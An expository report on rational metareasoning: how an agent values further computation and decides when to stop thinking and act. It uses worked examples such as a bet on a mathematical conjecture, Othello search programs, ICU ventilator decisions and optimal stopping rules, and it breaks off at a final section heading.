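# When to stop thinking and act: rational metareasoning for agents whose goals take unbounded computation to evaluate

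## What does it mean to decide how long to think?

Rational metareasoning is the theory of how an agent should decide what to think about and for how long. An agent is anything that chooses actions based on what it believes and wants, such as a person or a computer program. Thinking takes time, and often money or energy, and the situation may get worse while the agent thinks. The theory therefore treats each step of thinking as an action with an expected benefit and drawbacks. An agent should keep thinking as long as the expected benefit of some further step outweighs its drawbacks, and otherwise act in the world.

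Horvitz (1990), in *Computation and Action Under Bounded Resources*, a Stanford dissertation on medical decision programs, gives the example of a patient in intensive care who may have left-ventricular failure (the heart pumps too weakly) or hypovolemia (too little fluid in the circulation). A detailed probabilistic model could weigh the evidence for each, but the patient may not have time for it to run. Operators of a power plant with a possible coolant leak are in the same position. In both cases, the calculation would eventually end. The problem is harder for an agent whose goal depends on a fact that no fixed amount of computation is sure to settle, such as the truth of an open conjecture in mathematics. It is not obvious how long such an agent should think before it acts, or whether it would ever act.

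### Choosing under uncertainty

The standard account of rational choice leaves out the time and computation that thinking takes, so starting with it makes it easier to see what metareasoning adds. Suppose a fruit grower can pick her crop today or wait a week. The crop is worth 60 units to her today. If she waits and the week stays dry, the fruit ripens further and is worth 100. If she waits and it rains, much of the crop spoils and the rest is worth 20.

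The units measure *utility*, which is how good an outcome is by the agent's own standards and need not be money. The grower also has a *credence* that the week will stay dry, which is a degree of belief between 0 (certain that it won't) and 1 (certain that it will). Suppose her credence is 0.6. The *expected utility* of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by the agent's credence in each. Waiting has an expected utility of 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 20 = 68, against 60 for picking today, so she should wait. At a credence of 0.5 the two options are equal, and below that she should pick today.

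Horvitz's 1987 conference paper, *Reasoning about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints*, gives the usual reason for choosing by this sum. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that agents whose choices obey a short list of consistency conditions behave as though they assigned a utility to every outcome and maximised expected utility. Many people find these conditions hard to reject, so they accept the sum as a standard for good choices, regardless of how people choose in practice.

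Horvitz also notes that the axioms don't specify which possibilities to include in a model of the problem, how much detail to include, or which method of calculation to use when time is short. People who applied the theory mostly assumed that the agent had enough computing capacity to find the best action. The grower does, since her sum takes a few seconds, but a program that must reason about many interlinked diseases and symptoms may not. The computer scientist Gregory Cooper showed in 1987 that probabilistic inference over such networks is NP-hard, which in practice means that every known general method can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

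### Looking and thinking

Before she chooses, the grower can improve her credence by looking or by thinking. She can look by telephoning a weather forecaster, who may tell her something new. She can also think, since she may own thirty years of weather records and have never worked out how often a week like this one stayed dry. An evening of arithmetic would give her no information that wasn't already in the records, but it may change her credence from 0.6 to 0.4, and her decision with it.

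Chess is a purer example of learning by thinking. Both players see the whole board, and the rules already determine which moves win. A player who studies a position for ten minutes gets no new information from the world, but she may change her mind about her move. This report uses *computation* to mean a unit of such thinking, which may change the agent's credences and uses time or other resources. It is puzzling that a calculation can inform an agent about a claim that mathematics or logic already settles. Philosophers call the agent's state before the calculation *logical uncertainty*.

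The theory of gathering information came before the theory of deciding how long to think. In 1966 Ronald Howard, a founder of decision analysis, published "Information Value Theory", on what information is worth to someone making a decision. *The Fair Price to Pay a Spy* (2016) presents his example of a construction company bidding for a government contract. The bids are sealed and the lowest wins. The question is how much the company should pay a spy to learn the lowest rival bid before submitting its own.

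The same reasoning applies to the grower's smaller problem. Suppose she can call a forecaster who is never wrong. Before calling, she has a credence of 0.6 that he will predict a dry week, in which case she will wait and get 100, and a credence of 0.4 that he will predict rain, in which case she will pick today and get 60. Her expected utility is 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 60 = 84 with the call and 68 without it, so she should give up at most 16 units to make the call. This figure is the *value of perfect information*, which is how much better the agent would expect to do if it learned the truth for free before acting.

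The forecast is worth those 16 units only because it might change what she does. If a rained-on crop were still worth 70, she would wait whatever the forecaster said, and even a perfect forecast would be worth nothing to her. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an agent that maximises expected utility never expects to lose by taking in free evidence before it chooses, and expects to gain if the evidence might change its choice. So a standard agent's only reason to turn down evidence is the money, time or other resources needed to get it.

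### Two levels of choice

Metareasoning applies Howard's question to thinking rather than looking, and splits one decision into two. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, call the choice of an action in the world the *object-level* problem. For the grower, this is whether to pick or wait. The *metalevel* problem is which computation to do next, or whether to stop computing and act. For the grower, this includes whether to open the weather records and which years to start with.

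In their model, the agent must choose among several actions whose utilities it does not know. It can run computations whose results are evidence about those utilities. Each computation carries the same fixed penalty, a simplification they acknowledge. The agent's situation is the list of results it has obtained so far. Given that list, it either runs another computation or stops and takes the action with the highest expected utility. It aims to maximize the expected value of the final action's utility minus the total penalty for computing.

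Horvitz had made the same distinction in 1987, separating the value of the action that a computation leads to from the cost of the computation itself. His idea of cost was broader, and included both the delay while a doctor waits for a program's recommendation and the trouble the doctor may have in understanding it.

Programmers have gone wrong by blurring this distinction. Programs for the board game Go choose a move by simulating many random continuations of the game, and they need a rule for which move to simulate next. A popular rule, introduced by Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári in 2006, came from the theory of bandit problems, in which a gambler faces a row of slot machines with unknown odds and must decide which lever to pull. The gambler loses money on bad pulls, but the Go program loses nothing on the board by simulating a terrible move, and the simulation takes about as long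 as any other. Hay and colleagues argue that the borrowed rule therefore neglects moves that look poor so far, even when one more simulation of such a move might change the program's choice. They also argue that it provides no way to decide when to stop simulating, because bandit theory assumes an endless series of pulls, whereas a Go player must eventually move. Selection rules that they built for the metalevel problem did better than the bandit rule, both in single decisions and in Go.

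The idea of applying decision theory to thinking itself goes back to the 1960s. It was one of two responses to an objection by the economist Herbert Simon, who pointed out in 1955 that decision theory defines rational action for agents with unlimited computation, while real decision makers have limited time and limited minds. Much of their intelligence consists in finding solutions that are good enough, which he called *satisficing*. Early researchers in artificial intelligence largely agreed with him. According to Horvitz, they regarded decision theory as the ideal for an agent with enough resources but set it aside as too complex for any agent they could build.

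Medical computing went through a similar change. In the 1960s several teams built diagnostic programs based on probability theory. Within narrow fields these performed about as well as experts, but they relied on assumptions such as that a patient has only one disease at a time. When researchers tried to cover more of medicine in the 1970s, many gave up on probability and wrote rules of thumb, partly to avoid those assumptions. Researchers later found that several of these rules imposed assumptions that were at least as restrictive but harder to spot.

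The other response was to keep decision theory and have it account for the time and effort that thinking takes. In 1968 James Matheson, drawing on Howard's work, observed that choosing computations is itself a decision problem and can be analyzed with the same methods as any other. The same year, Good independently proposed controlling a chess program's search this way, so that the program would examine a line of play only if doing so was expected to lead to a better move. He later used the term *type II rationality* for the behavior of an agent that solves this metalevel problem optimally before it acts.

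A type II agent can look like a satisficer because both stop short of the best conceivable answer, but they stop for different reasons. Suppose the grower is content with any plan worth at least 50 units. As a simple satisficer, she notices that picking today brings 60, picks, and never works out that waiting was worth 68. As a type II agent, she would first consider whether a few seconds of arithmetic had a fair chance of improving her plan by more than the seconds were worth to her. Here they clearly did. If a storm were already overhead, they might not, and the type II agent would also pick at once. Horvitz similarly argues that for a machine under time pressure, a crude reflex that often chooses wrongly can have a higher expected utility than a careful analysis that misses the deadline.

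These proposals got little further until the 1980s, when several researchers took them up again. Horvitz built a program called Protos, which tracked the progress of its own calculations on problems in critical-care medicine to decide when to stop and recommend a treatment. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald put the metalevel problem into a general mathematical form and tried it on the board game Othello, with encouraging results. The core of their work is a formula that values one more computation by how much it is expected to improve the final action, minus the loss from the time it takes.

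### A bet on a conjecture

All of these agents think about questions that are manageable, at least in principle. For example, an agent that must correctly state how many coins are in a jar holding at most a thousand knows before it starts that a thousand steps of counting will be enough. The agent has no such bound if its goal is to be right about a conjecture on all whole numbers, such as the claim that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. It can test 4, then 6, then 8, and one failure would refute the claim. But however many numbers pass, infinitely many remain, and the next might be the exception. A proof would show that the claim is true, but the agent cannot tell in advance how long the search for one will take, or whether it will succeed.

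The second goal is a *goal with unbounded evaluation*, meaning that no amount of computation fixed in advance is sure to show whether the agent has met it. The agent could still find out early, for example by finding a counterexample on the first day.

An example with definite numbers makes the problem easier to handle. An agent must bet on whether a certain conjecture about all whole numbers is true. It can bet either way, and the payoffs, in units of utility, are these:

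| | Conjecture is true | Conjecture is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet "true" | 100 | 0 |
| Bet "false" | 0 | 100 |

The agent's credence in the conjecture is 0.7. If it had to bet at once, "true" would have an expected utility of 70 and "false" 30. The payoff depends only on whether the bet is correct, so the agent can meet its goal even if nobody ever proves or refutes the conjecture.

Before betting, the agent may run checks. Each check is a block of computation that searches for a counterexample among numbers not yet searched, and it costs 2 units. If the conjecture is false, each check has a probability of one half of finding a counterexample, regardless of earlier results. If the conjecture is true, no check will find one. The agent may run as many checks as it likes and stop after any of them. Its net payoff is the bet's payoff minus the cost of the checks. After three checks, a correct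 bet leaves it with 94 units and a wrong bet leaves it 6 units down.

The constant one half is an idealisation, because a real search has no such steady odds, and the constant price is one too. Otherwise, the example has the same structure as the model in Hay and colleagues. The two bets are the object-level actions, and at the metalevel the agent chooses between another check and stopping. The possible results are unusually simple. If the agent finds a counterexample, its credence in the conjecture drops to 0 and it can bet "false" and be certain of winning. Otherwise, it has run some number of checks and found nothing. Each of these checks raises its credence a little, but no number of them raises it to 1. So if the conjecture is true, the agent will never reach a result that ends the inquiry, and it must choose for itself when to stop checking and bet.

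## How is one more step of thinking valued?

The agent betting on the conjecture needs to estimate the *value of computation* of its next check, which is the expected gain in the chosen action's utility minus the utility lost by computing. Russell and Wefald gave their formula for it in 1991, in the article "Principles of Metareasoning" and the book *Do the Right Thing*.

### Russell and Wefald's formula

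At any moment, some action looks best to the agent given what it has worked out so far. Liu (1999), in *Rational Metareasoning*, a summary of the book's third chapter, calls this action α. If the agent had to act now, it would take α. Suppose it first runs a computation S, and let αₛ be the action that looks best once S ends, which may still be α. The value of S is then

V(S) = U(αₛ, taken after S) − U(α, taken now)

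where U is the utility of taking an action at the stated time. The difference combines two effects, since S may lead the agent to a better action but also delays it. To separate them, Russell and Wefald assume that waiting lowers the utility of every action by the same amount, which depends only on how long S lasts. The formula becomes

V(S) = [U(αₛ) − U(α)] − TC(|S|)

where |S| is the duration of S and TC is the cost of that much time. The bracket is the benefit of S.

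The agent cannot use this formula directly, because before running S it knows neither which action S will favour nor the true utilities. Instead, for each possible result of S, it works out the expected utility every action would then have and subtracts α's from the highest. The expected benefit is the average of these differences, weighted by the agent's credence in each result.

In the bet, α is "true". The agent has credence 0.3 that the conjecture is false, and if it is false, a check has a 0.5 chance of finding a counterexample, so the first check has a 0.15 chance of finding one. If it does, the agent switches to "false", which is then worth 100 while "true" is worth 0, a gap of 100. If it finds nothing, the agent still bets "true" and the gap is 0. The expected benefit is 0.15 × 100 + 0.85 × 0 = 15. The check costs 2, so the value of computation is 13.

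Both sides of each gap use the estimates the agent would have after the check. Comparing with the old estimate of 70 gives the same average gain of 15, but divides it differently: a counterexample brings a gain of 30, and a check that finds nothing brings a gain of 12.4, because it raises the agent's credence to 0.824 and the expected utility of "true" to 82.4. The agent was going to bet "true" anyway, so the higher credence doesn't improve its action, and all 15 units come from the chance that it will change its bet.

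### Computations that cannot change the choice

Like the grower's forecast, a computation has no benefit if none of its possible results would change the agent's choice. Suppose a different check would move the agent's credence from 0.7 to either 0.6 or 0.8, with equal probability. The agent would bet "true" in both cases, so the check would make its credence better informed but reduce its payoff by 2 units. In the original problem, any further check after the agent finds a counterexample also has no benefit.

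Game-playing programs routinely use this principle. Suppose a program values its best move so far at 50 and, while examining a rival move, finds a reply by the opponent that would leave it with only 40. The opponent can choose this reply, so the rival move is worth at most 40. Alpha-beta search, the standard search method for such games, therefore skips the other replies to it. *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (Russell, 2013; first appeared in 1990) derives similar tests from the value of computation, by working out when the expected benefit of examining a position must be zero.

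When the benefit isn't zero, its size depends on how far the estimates might move. Suppose the best move is worth m and the program is thinking of examining a rival. If p(x) is the probability density that the rival's new estimate will be x, the expected benefit is

∫ p(x) (x − m) dx, over all x greater than m.

Estimates below m add no benefit, because the program would then keep its present move. Say m is 50 and the rival looks worth 45. If the examination could leave the rival's estimate at 60, 45 or 30 with equal chances, the expected benefit is about 3.3. If the only possible estimates are 47, 45 and 43, the expected benefit is zero. So a move that looks clearly worse may deserve more thought than one that is nearly as good, if the program is less sure about it.

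*Application to Problem-Solving Search* (Prasangsit, 1999), a summary of the book's fifth chapter, describes how Russell and Wefald also applied the rule to finding short routes. The program's estimate of a route's length is never too high, just as a straight-line distance would never be, so more search can raise an estimate but never lower it. Suppose the leading route has an estimate of 10 km and the next best 12 km. Searching the second route further is pointless, because its estimate can only rise. The program would switch routes only if the leader turned out to be longer than 12 km. That would require every way of completing the leading route to exceed 12 km, so the program first examines the one least likely to do so. If that one stays below 12 km, the program has confirmed its choice with little work.

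### Three simplifying assumptions

An ideal agent would consider whole sequences of computations, because one step may be useful only for what it lets the agent learn from the next. The number of sequences grows too fast for this to be practical, so Russell and Wefald had their programs compare single steps and value each as though the agent would act immediately after it. Liu calls this the single-step assumption.

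The assumption that the program will act after one more step of thinking can make it stop too early. Suppose again that the best move is worth 50 and a rival 45, and that examining either of two positions might raise the rival's estimate by 3. One such rise would bring the rival only to 48, which wouldn't change the program's choice, so neither examination has value on its own. Both together might raise the rival to 51 and change the move, but the program would examine neither position. Russell and Wefald (1989) call the assumption "untenable in general" in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, but they used it in their program anyway.

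The second assumption is that a computation about one option does not change the estimates of the others. In a game, the possible continuations form a tree, and examining a position in one branch changes only the estimates on the path from there back to the current position. This assumption fails in real games. For example, a program that finds an unexpected threat after one move may have reason to lower its estimates of several other moves that allow the same threat. The third assumption is that the time cost is separate and the same for every action.

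The bet satisfies the third assumption, since each check costs 2 units whichever way the agent then bets. It violates the second, because both bets depend on the same fact, so every check that raises the value of one lowers the value of the other. This doesn't matter here, since the agent can easily work out how each check affects both. The single-step assumption is also harmless here, because each check that finds nothing makes the next one less valuable.

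### The Othello experiments

Russell and Wefald built an Othello program, MGSS*, that repeatedly ran the computation with the highest value, meaning its expected benefit minus a penalty for the time it would take. When no computation had a positive value, the program played the move that looked best. It used statistics they had gathered from Othello positions to predict how far a computation might shift its estimates. Russell and Wefald report that MGSS* soundly beat an alpha-beta program while examining significantly fewer positions. Both programs used the same *evaluation function*, the formula that scores a position without looking further ahead, so the advantage came from better choices about which positions to examine.

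In MGSS*, a single computation evaluated all the replies to a position. Russell's 1990 paper describes a successor, MGSS2, that evaluates one reply at a time and can stop partway through. MGSS2 must therefore estimate a move's value when it has evaluated only some of the replies. The opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the program, which may be one that MGSS2 hasn't evaluated. Suppose eight replies remain, each with a 10% chance of being worse than the worst so far. If these chances are independent, as Russell assumes, the chance that at least one reply is worse is 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57%. MGSS2 lowers its estimate of the move to account for this chance before it evaluates any of the eight.

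Russell played MGSS2 against alpha-beta search at two fixed depths:

| Alpha-beta's depth | Games won by MGSS2 | Games won by alpha-beta | Positions examined by MGSS2 | Positions examined by alpha-beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 moves ahead | 8 | 8 | 9,280 | 44,866 |
| 6 moves ahead | 6 | 2 | 76,371 | 4,640,323 |

At depth 6, MGSS2 examined about one sixtieth as many positions. The 6–2 score is weak evidence that it was the stronger player, since a player with even odds in every game would win at least six out of eight about one time in seven. The saving in positions is far too large to be luck, but it overstates the saving in time, because it leaves out the work MGSS2 does to decide which computations are worth doing. Russell himself calls the results preliminary.

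### Horvitz's version, for patients who cannot wait

*Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) defines a similar quantity, the *expected value of computation*. This is the change in overall utility that the agent expects from spending a given further amount of resources on reasoning. Overall utility depends on both the quality of the agent's decision and the resources, such as time and memory, that its reasoning has used. If overall utility is the value of the decision minus a penalty for the resources used, the expected value of computation is the expected improvement in the decision minus the increase in the penalty, as in Russell and Wefald's formula.

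In medicine they often aren't simply additive. In Horvitz and colleagues' example, a 75-year-old woman in intensive care suddenly has trouble breathing. She may be in mild distress or in respiratory failure, and her doctors must decide whether to put her on a mechanical ventilator. If she doesn't need it, she may be hard to wean off it and could catch pneumonia during a long stay. If she does need it and doesn't get it, she faces a high risk of cardiac arrest. Ventilating her therefore has the higher expected utility only when the probability of respiratory failure is above some threshold.

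Delay harms her only if she is in respiratory failure, which is what the program is trying to work out. The higher its credence that she is failing, the more harm it should expect from each second of delay. Russell and Wefald's separate time cost cannot represent this. Delay also raises the threshold for treatment. The longer a failing patient waits, the less good the ventilator can do, so a higher probability of failure is needed to justify its risks. Eventually, treating her is no better than not treating her.

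Horvitz's program Protos can use a method that computes upper and lower bounds on the probability and tightens them as it runs. Horvitz and colleagues tried this on a network of 37 linked medical variables. On their computer, the gap between the bounds typically halved about every 36 seconds, so after 72 seconds it was about 0.25. Suppose the bounds were then 0.55 and 0.80 and the threshold for using the ventilator was 0.40. Even the lower bound is above the threshold, so an exact answer would not change the recommendation, and the program should stop and recommend the ventilator.

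If the threshold lies between the bounds, Horvitz and colleagues assume that the exact answer is equally likely to be any value between them. This lets Protos calculate how often a narrower interval would change the recommendation, how much that would improve the patient's prospects, and how much harm the delay would do. It continues as long as some further amount of computing has a positive expected value. In their sample runs, the program could reach a decision well before it had finished the calculation.

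They also define the *expected value of perfect computation*, which is the value of having the finished calculation immediately and for free. For the patient, this is less than the value of perfect information, because the finished calculation might only give an 80% probability that she is in respiratory failure, while with perfect information the doctor would know whether she is.

### Solving the bet

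The same method gives a complete plan for the bet. If the conjecture is false, the chance that n checks all miss the counterexample is 0.5ⁿ. By Bayes' rule, the agent's credence in the conjecture after n checks without a counterexample is

0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5ⁿ).

The next check succeeds with a probability equal to half the agent's credence that the conjecture is false. Success raises the payoff from 0 to 100, so the expected gain is 100 times that probability:

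| Checks so far, no counterexample | Credence in the conjecture | Expected gain from the next check | Gain minus cost of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.700 | 15.00 | 13.00 |
| 1 | 0.824 | 8.82 | 6.82 |
| 2 | 0.903 | 4.84 | 2.84 |
| 3 | 0.949 | 2.54 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.974 | 1.30 | −0.70 |

The agent therefore runs up to four checks. If one finds a counterexample, the agent stops and bets "false". If none does, it bets "true" at a credence of 0.974, because a fifth check would subtract 2 units from its payoff and add only 1.30 in expectation. Later checks would add even less, so planning several checks ahead would not change this decision.

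An agent that stops after four checks has verified nothing conclusively, but it bets anyway because the remaining chance of error is too small to justify another check.

At the start, the plan has an expected net payoff of 91.4 units, compared with 70 for betting immediately. The value of perfect information is 30 units, because an agent that knew the truth would always win 100. The plan gains 21.4 of those 30 units. Of the remaining 8.6, checks use up about 6.7 on average, rather than the full 8 for four checks, because the agent stops early if it finds a counterexample. The other 1.9 are the expected loss from the 1.9% chance that the conjecture is false and all four checks miss it.

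### Planning the time in advance

The agent in the bet decides after each result whether to continue. An agent can instead decide in advance how long to think. Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy developed this idea in "An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning" (1988), which introduced *anytime algorithms*. An anytime algorithm can be interrupted at any point and still give an answer, which tends to improve the longer the algorithm runs. For example, a program that plans a delivery round might start with any route that visits every address and then look for shorter ones. Protos's method of bounding a probability is also an anytime algorithm.

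A *performance profile* gives the expected quality of an algorithm's answer after each amount of running time. An agent that has one can subtract the value lost to delay and choose the running time with the highest net value. It doesn't need to know how the algorithm works.

For the bet, the profile is the agent's expected payoff after a given number of checks, before subtracting their cost. It is 70 with no checks, then 85, 92.5, 96.25 and 98.125 after one, two, three and four, so each check halves the gap to 100. If the agent had to buy all its checks at the start, its expected payoff after costs would be 83 units with one check, 88.5 with two, 90.25 with three and 90.125 with four. It should therefore buy three, one fewer than the most it would run if it could decide after each check whether to continue.

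The fourth check is worth less when scheduled in advance, because one of the first three may find a counterexample and make it unnecessary. Averaged over all cases, it gains 1.875 units, which is less than the amount deducted for running it. If the first three find none, the fourth gains 2.54 units. An agent that can watch its results therefore expects 91.4 units, compared with 90.25 for one that follows the profile. A profile is still useful when nobody can monitor the computation, or when an agent must divide its time among several problems before starting any of them.

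### Can time and the quality of a decision be compared?

All these methods subtract the cost of thinking from the improvement in the decision, so both must be in the same unit. One objection is that they have no common unit, since time is measured in seconds and the quality of a decision might be measured by its chance of being right.

Utility applies to whole outcomes, such as getting the right treatment ten minutes late or the wrong treatment immediately, rather than to time and decision quality separately. A doctor who has to choose between these outcomes must rank them somehow. Horvitz and colleagues suggest describing the harm of delay by the probability that the patient will have a cardiac arrest, given how long treatment takes to begin, rather than converting seconds directly into quality. The doctor can then compare this risk with the risks of a wrong decision, since both are risks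 of harm to the same patient.

In the bet, winning is worth 100 and losing is worth 0, so one common unit equals one percentage point of the chance of winning. If each check subtracts 2 units, the agent would accept, say, an 88% chance of winning instead of 90% to avoid one check.

The reply assumes that the agent can rank any two outcomes, which is one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. Some philosophers reject this condition. They might say, for example, that there is no fact about how many years of a mathematician's life a proof is worth. She must still stop at some point, but her stopping shows only that she made a choice, not that she had a definite number of years in mind or that she would stop at the same point another time.

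Even if we accept the reply, the value of time may be hard to work out. In his Othello tests, Russell tuned it at each depth until the program played at least as well as its opponent. In a timed game, the real value of a second is how much worse the program's later moves will be without it, which is hard to estimate during play.

The effect of deducting the wrong amount for each check depends on the problem, and in the bet it is small. Suppose the right deduction is 2 units per check. An agent that deducts 4 will stop after at most three checks, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.4 units out of 91.4. An agent that deducts 1 will run up to five checks, which lowers it by 0.5. The losses are small because each check gains roughly half as much as the one before, so doubling or halving the deduction changes the stopping point by only one check, and the gain from a check near that point is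 about equal to the right deduction.

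## When should a rational agent stop thinking?

The agent in the bet stops after four clean checks (checks that find no counterexample) because a fifth would cost more than it is expected to add. The agent is looking only one check ahead, which gives the right answer for the bet but the wrong one in many other problems. Explaining the difference requires a model of the whole task of choosing computations. Hay and colleagues introduced one in 2012 and proved several results about how long an ideal agent would think.

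### The metalevel decision process

Their model is a kind of *Markov decision process*, the standard mathematical description of an agent that makes a sequence of choices. At each step, the agent is in some state, takes an action, receives a reward (which may be negative) and moves to a new state. The probability of each new state depends only on the current state and the action. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every state, and an optimal policy has the highest expected total reward.

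The states of a *metalevel decision process* are states of belief, whereas the states of a decision process are usually physical, such as the position of a robot. For Hay and colleagues, the state is the agent's list of results so far, and the actions are the available computations and stopping. A computation has a reward of −c, where c is its cost, and adds one result to the list. Each possible result has a probability equal to the agent's credence in it. Stopping ends the process and has a reward equal to the expected utility of the action that now looks best.

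In the bet, the agent only needs to remember how many clean checks it has run, or that it has found a counterexample. It can find the optimal policy by working backwards from a state where it should clearly stop. After five clean checks its credence in the conjecture is 0.987, so even learning the truth would add only 1.3 units, which is less than the price of a check. Stopping there is right and is worth 98.7. The agent can use this figure to compare its options after four clean checks, then after three, and so on:

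| Clean checks so far | Value of stopping now | Value of one more check, then the best plan |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 97.4 | 96.7 |
| 3 | 94.9 | 95.5 |
| 2 | 90.3 | 93.7 |
| 1 | 82.4 | 92.2 |
| 0 | 70.0 | 91.4 |

The values leave out losses from earlier checks, since the agent cannot recover them. The table confirms the plan of up to four checks and its value of 91.4.

In *Search as Computation Allocation*, Tuisov (2026) shows that the same model fits any finite procedure whose internal steps matter only through the resources they use and the final output. This includes route finding and game-tree search. He notes that solving the model exactly is generally as hard as solving the original problem. The bet can be solved in five lines of arithmetic, but a Go program has far too many possible belief states to work through. Results that hold without a full solution are therefore more useful.

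### A limit on the average amount of thinking

One such result limits the expected number of computations. An optimal agent does at least as well as one that acts immediately, because it could have acted immediately. Its final choice is also no better, on average, than the choice of an agent that knows the truth. So thinking can improve its choice by at most the value of perfect information, and it cannot spend more than that on average. Dividing by the cost of one computation gives

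expected number of computations ≤ value of perfect information / c.

In the bet this limit is 30/2 = 15 checks. The optimal policy runs 3.4 checks on average, so the limit is loose, but the agent can calculate it without knowing anything about the checks except their cost. The limit would still be 15 if the agent attempted proofs instead of searching for counterexamples, as long as each attempt cost 2 units.

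An optimal agent therefore stops with probability one. If a policy had even a 1% chance of never stopping, its expected cost would be infinite. Since no bet pays more than 100, the policy would be infinitely worse than betting at once. The limit on the average number of checks also makes very long deliberation unlikely. If an agent runs at most 15 checks on average, the chance that it runs 150 or more is at most one in ten. Both results assume that each computation has a cost.

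### Deliberation with no upper limit

An agent can run few computations on average and still have no upper limit on how many it might run. In Hay and colleagues' example, an agent chooses between two options, which we can treat as moves in a game. The first move wins half the time. The second wins either 1/3 or 2/3 of the time, and the agent considers these two possibilities equally likely. It can simulate games that begin with the second move. Suppose a win is worth 100 units and each simulation subtracts 0.5 units.

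Each simulated win doubles the odds that the second move is the better one, and each loss halves them. The odds therefore depend only on the program's lead, which is wins minus losses. With a lead of 2, the odds are 4 to 1 and the second move is worth 60, so the program should stop and play it. With a lead of −2, it should stop and play the first move, which is worth 50. With a lead of −1, 0 or 1, it should run another simulation.

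Starting from a tie, the program returns to a tie after two simulations if it wins one and loses the other. The probability of this is 2 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, whichever success rate is the true one. Hay and colleagues give 1/3, which seems to be a slip and doesn't affect their point. The program is still undecided after ten simulations in 1.7% of cases and after twenty in 0.03%. This probability never reaches zero, so no number of simulations fixed in advance is sure to be enough. But the program eventually stops with probability 1, after 3.6 simulations on average.

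This example shows that a rational agent can spend more on a decision than the decision is worth. Perfect information would be worth 8.3 units here, while eighteen simulations use 9 units, and the program runs at least that many about once in 650 cases. This is still rational because the program cannot recover what it has spent, and at every tie it has the same beliefs and options as at the start, so if the first simulation was worth running, the next one is too.

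The bet is different, because the agent can never return to an earlier state of belief and never runs more than four checks.

### When looking one step ahead is enough

Russell and Wefald's single-step assumption leads to the *one-step rule*, which is to continue only if the next computation is worth its cost. The rule fails in the two-move example. After one simulated win, the second move is worth 55.6. Another win would make the program more confident in that move, and a loss would bring back the tie. Neither result would justify switching moves, so the next simulation has no benefit by itself and a program following the one-step rule stops. But continuing until the lead reaches 2 or −2 is worth 56.5 after costs. Over the whole problem, a one-step agent expects 52.3 units and an optimal agent expects 53.2.

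The loss can be much larger when thinking requires preparation. Suppose the agent in the bet must spend 2 units writing the search program before its first check. Writing the program cannot reveal a counterexample, so an agent following the one-step rule skips it and bets immediately for an expected 70. An agent that plans ahead writes the program and expects 89.4. Tuisov points out that tree-search programs constantly face this problem, because examining a position is often useful only because it lets the program examine the positions that follow.

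The one-step rule can stop too early, but in this model it never continues too long. It continues only when doing one more computation and then stopping is better than stopping now. An optimal agent could follow the same plan, so it should also continue.

Hay and colleagues also show when the rule is right to stop. Suppose the one-step rule stops in every state of some group, and no computation leads out of the group. Then the optimal policy also stops in all of those states, because each further computation would lose more than it gained on average, and so would any plan made up of such computations. In the bet, the group contains the states with four or more clean checks and the state in which the agent has a counterexample. Further checks never lead out of this group, so the one-step rule matches the optimal policy. If the agent must first write the search program, the rule also stops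 at the start, but writing the program leads out of the group to a state where checks are worth running.

Statisticians call this the *monotone case*, from work by Chow and Robbins on when to stop a sequence of observations. *Monotone Multiple Stopping and Last-Success Problems* (Ano, 2026) examines how easily the one-step rule can fail to be optimal. If an agent may stop several times, for example to sell several items one after another, the rule can be strictly worse than the best policy even though it is optimal for a single sale. It can also fail when the agent is learning a success rate as it goes. An agent unsure how well its own search works may have a similar problem, since a new result could raise its estimate of the search's power and make further searching worthwhile again.

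The number of simulations worth running can be bounded even when a success rate is uncertain. Hay and colleagues return to the choice between a move with a known success rate and an uncertain one, but now let the uncertain rate be anything from 0 to 1 with equal probability. If the known rate is λ and c is the cost of a simulation as a fraction of the value of a win, the optimal policy runs at most λ(1 − λ)/c − 3 simulations. For a known rate of one half and the same c as before, the maximum is 47. The bound exists because each simulation can change the estimated rate less than the one before, so after some point no single simulation is worth its cost, whatever the later results. By contrast, when the only possible rates were 1/3 and 2/3, a win after equal numbers of wins and losses doubled the odds of the higher rate, however many simulations had already been run.

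Diminishing returns also lead to a simple stopping rule in *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2026), which studies a language model that repeatedly revises a piece of code. A test suite scores each version for correctness, speed and memory use. Each revision costs money, and the system keeps the best version so far. Hammar and colleagues ran three commercial models for ten rounds on 50 programming tasks and found that most of the improvement came in the first three or four rounds. They prove that if a higher score always leaves less to gain from another revision, the best policy is to stop once the score passes a threshold that is the same in every round. The best version's score never falls, so a revision that isn't worth its price now won't be worth it later. The proof treats curves fitted to the 50 tasks as exact, but the resulting policies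 were more cost-efficient in tests than earlier stopping rules.

### The blinkered policy

Hay and colleagues propose the *blinkered policy* as a compromise between the one-step rule and a full solution. A blinkered agent considers any number of further computations, provided that they all concern the same option. For each option, it estimates how much it could gain by studying that option for as long as seems worthwhile, while its estimates of the others stay the same. It then starts studying the most promising option, or stops if none is worth studying.

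This avoids the mistake in the example of the two moves, since the program would take into account that several simulations of the second move could change its choice. The method also needs little computation. It treats each option as a separate small problem, comparing it with a fixed alternative worth as much as the best of the others, so the work grows only in proportion to the number of options. But it relies on Russell and Wefald's assumption that computations about one option give no information about the others, which the bet violates.

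Even with independent options, a blinkered agent can stop too early. Suppose option A is worth 55 or 65 and option B is worth 50 or 60, with equal probability, and the agent gives up 0.5 units to learn either value. It currently prefers A, which averages 60, to B, which averages 55. Learning only A's value cannot help, because even 55 is no worse than the estimate for B. Learning only B's value cannot help either, because B is worth at most 60, the same as the estimate for A. But there is a one in four chance that A is worth 55 and B is worth 60, in which case switching to B would gain 5 units. The blinkered agent misses a better plan, which is to look at A and then look at B only if A is worth 55. This plan uses 0.75 units on average and gains 1.25.

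### Why thinking is not like gambling

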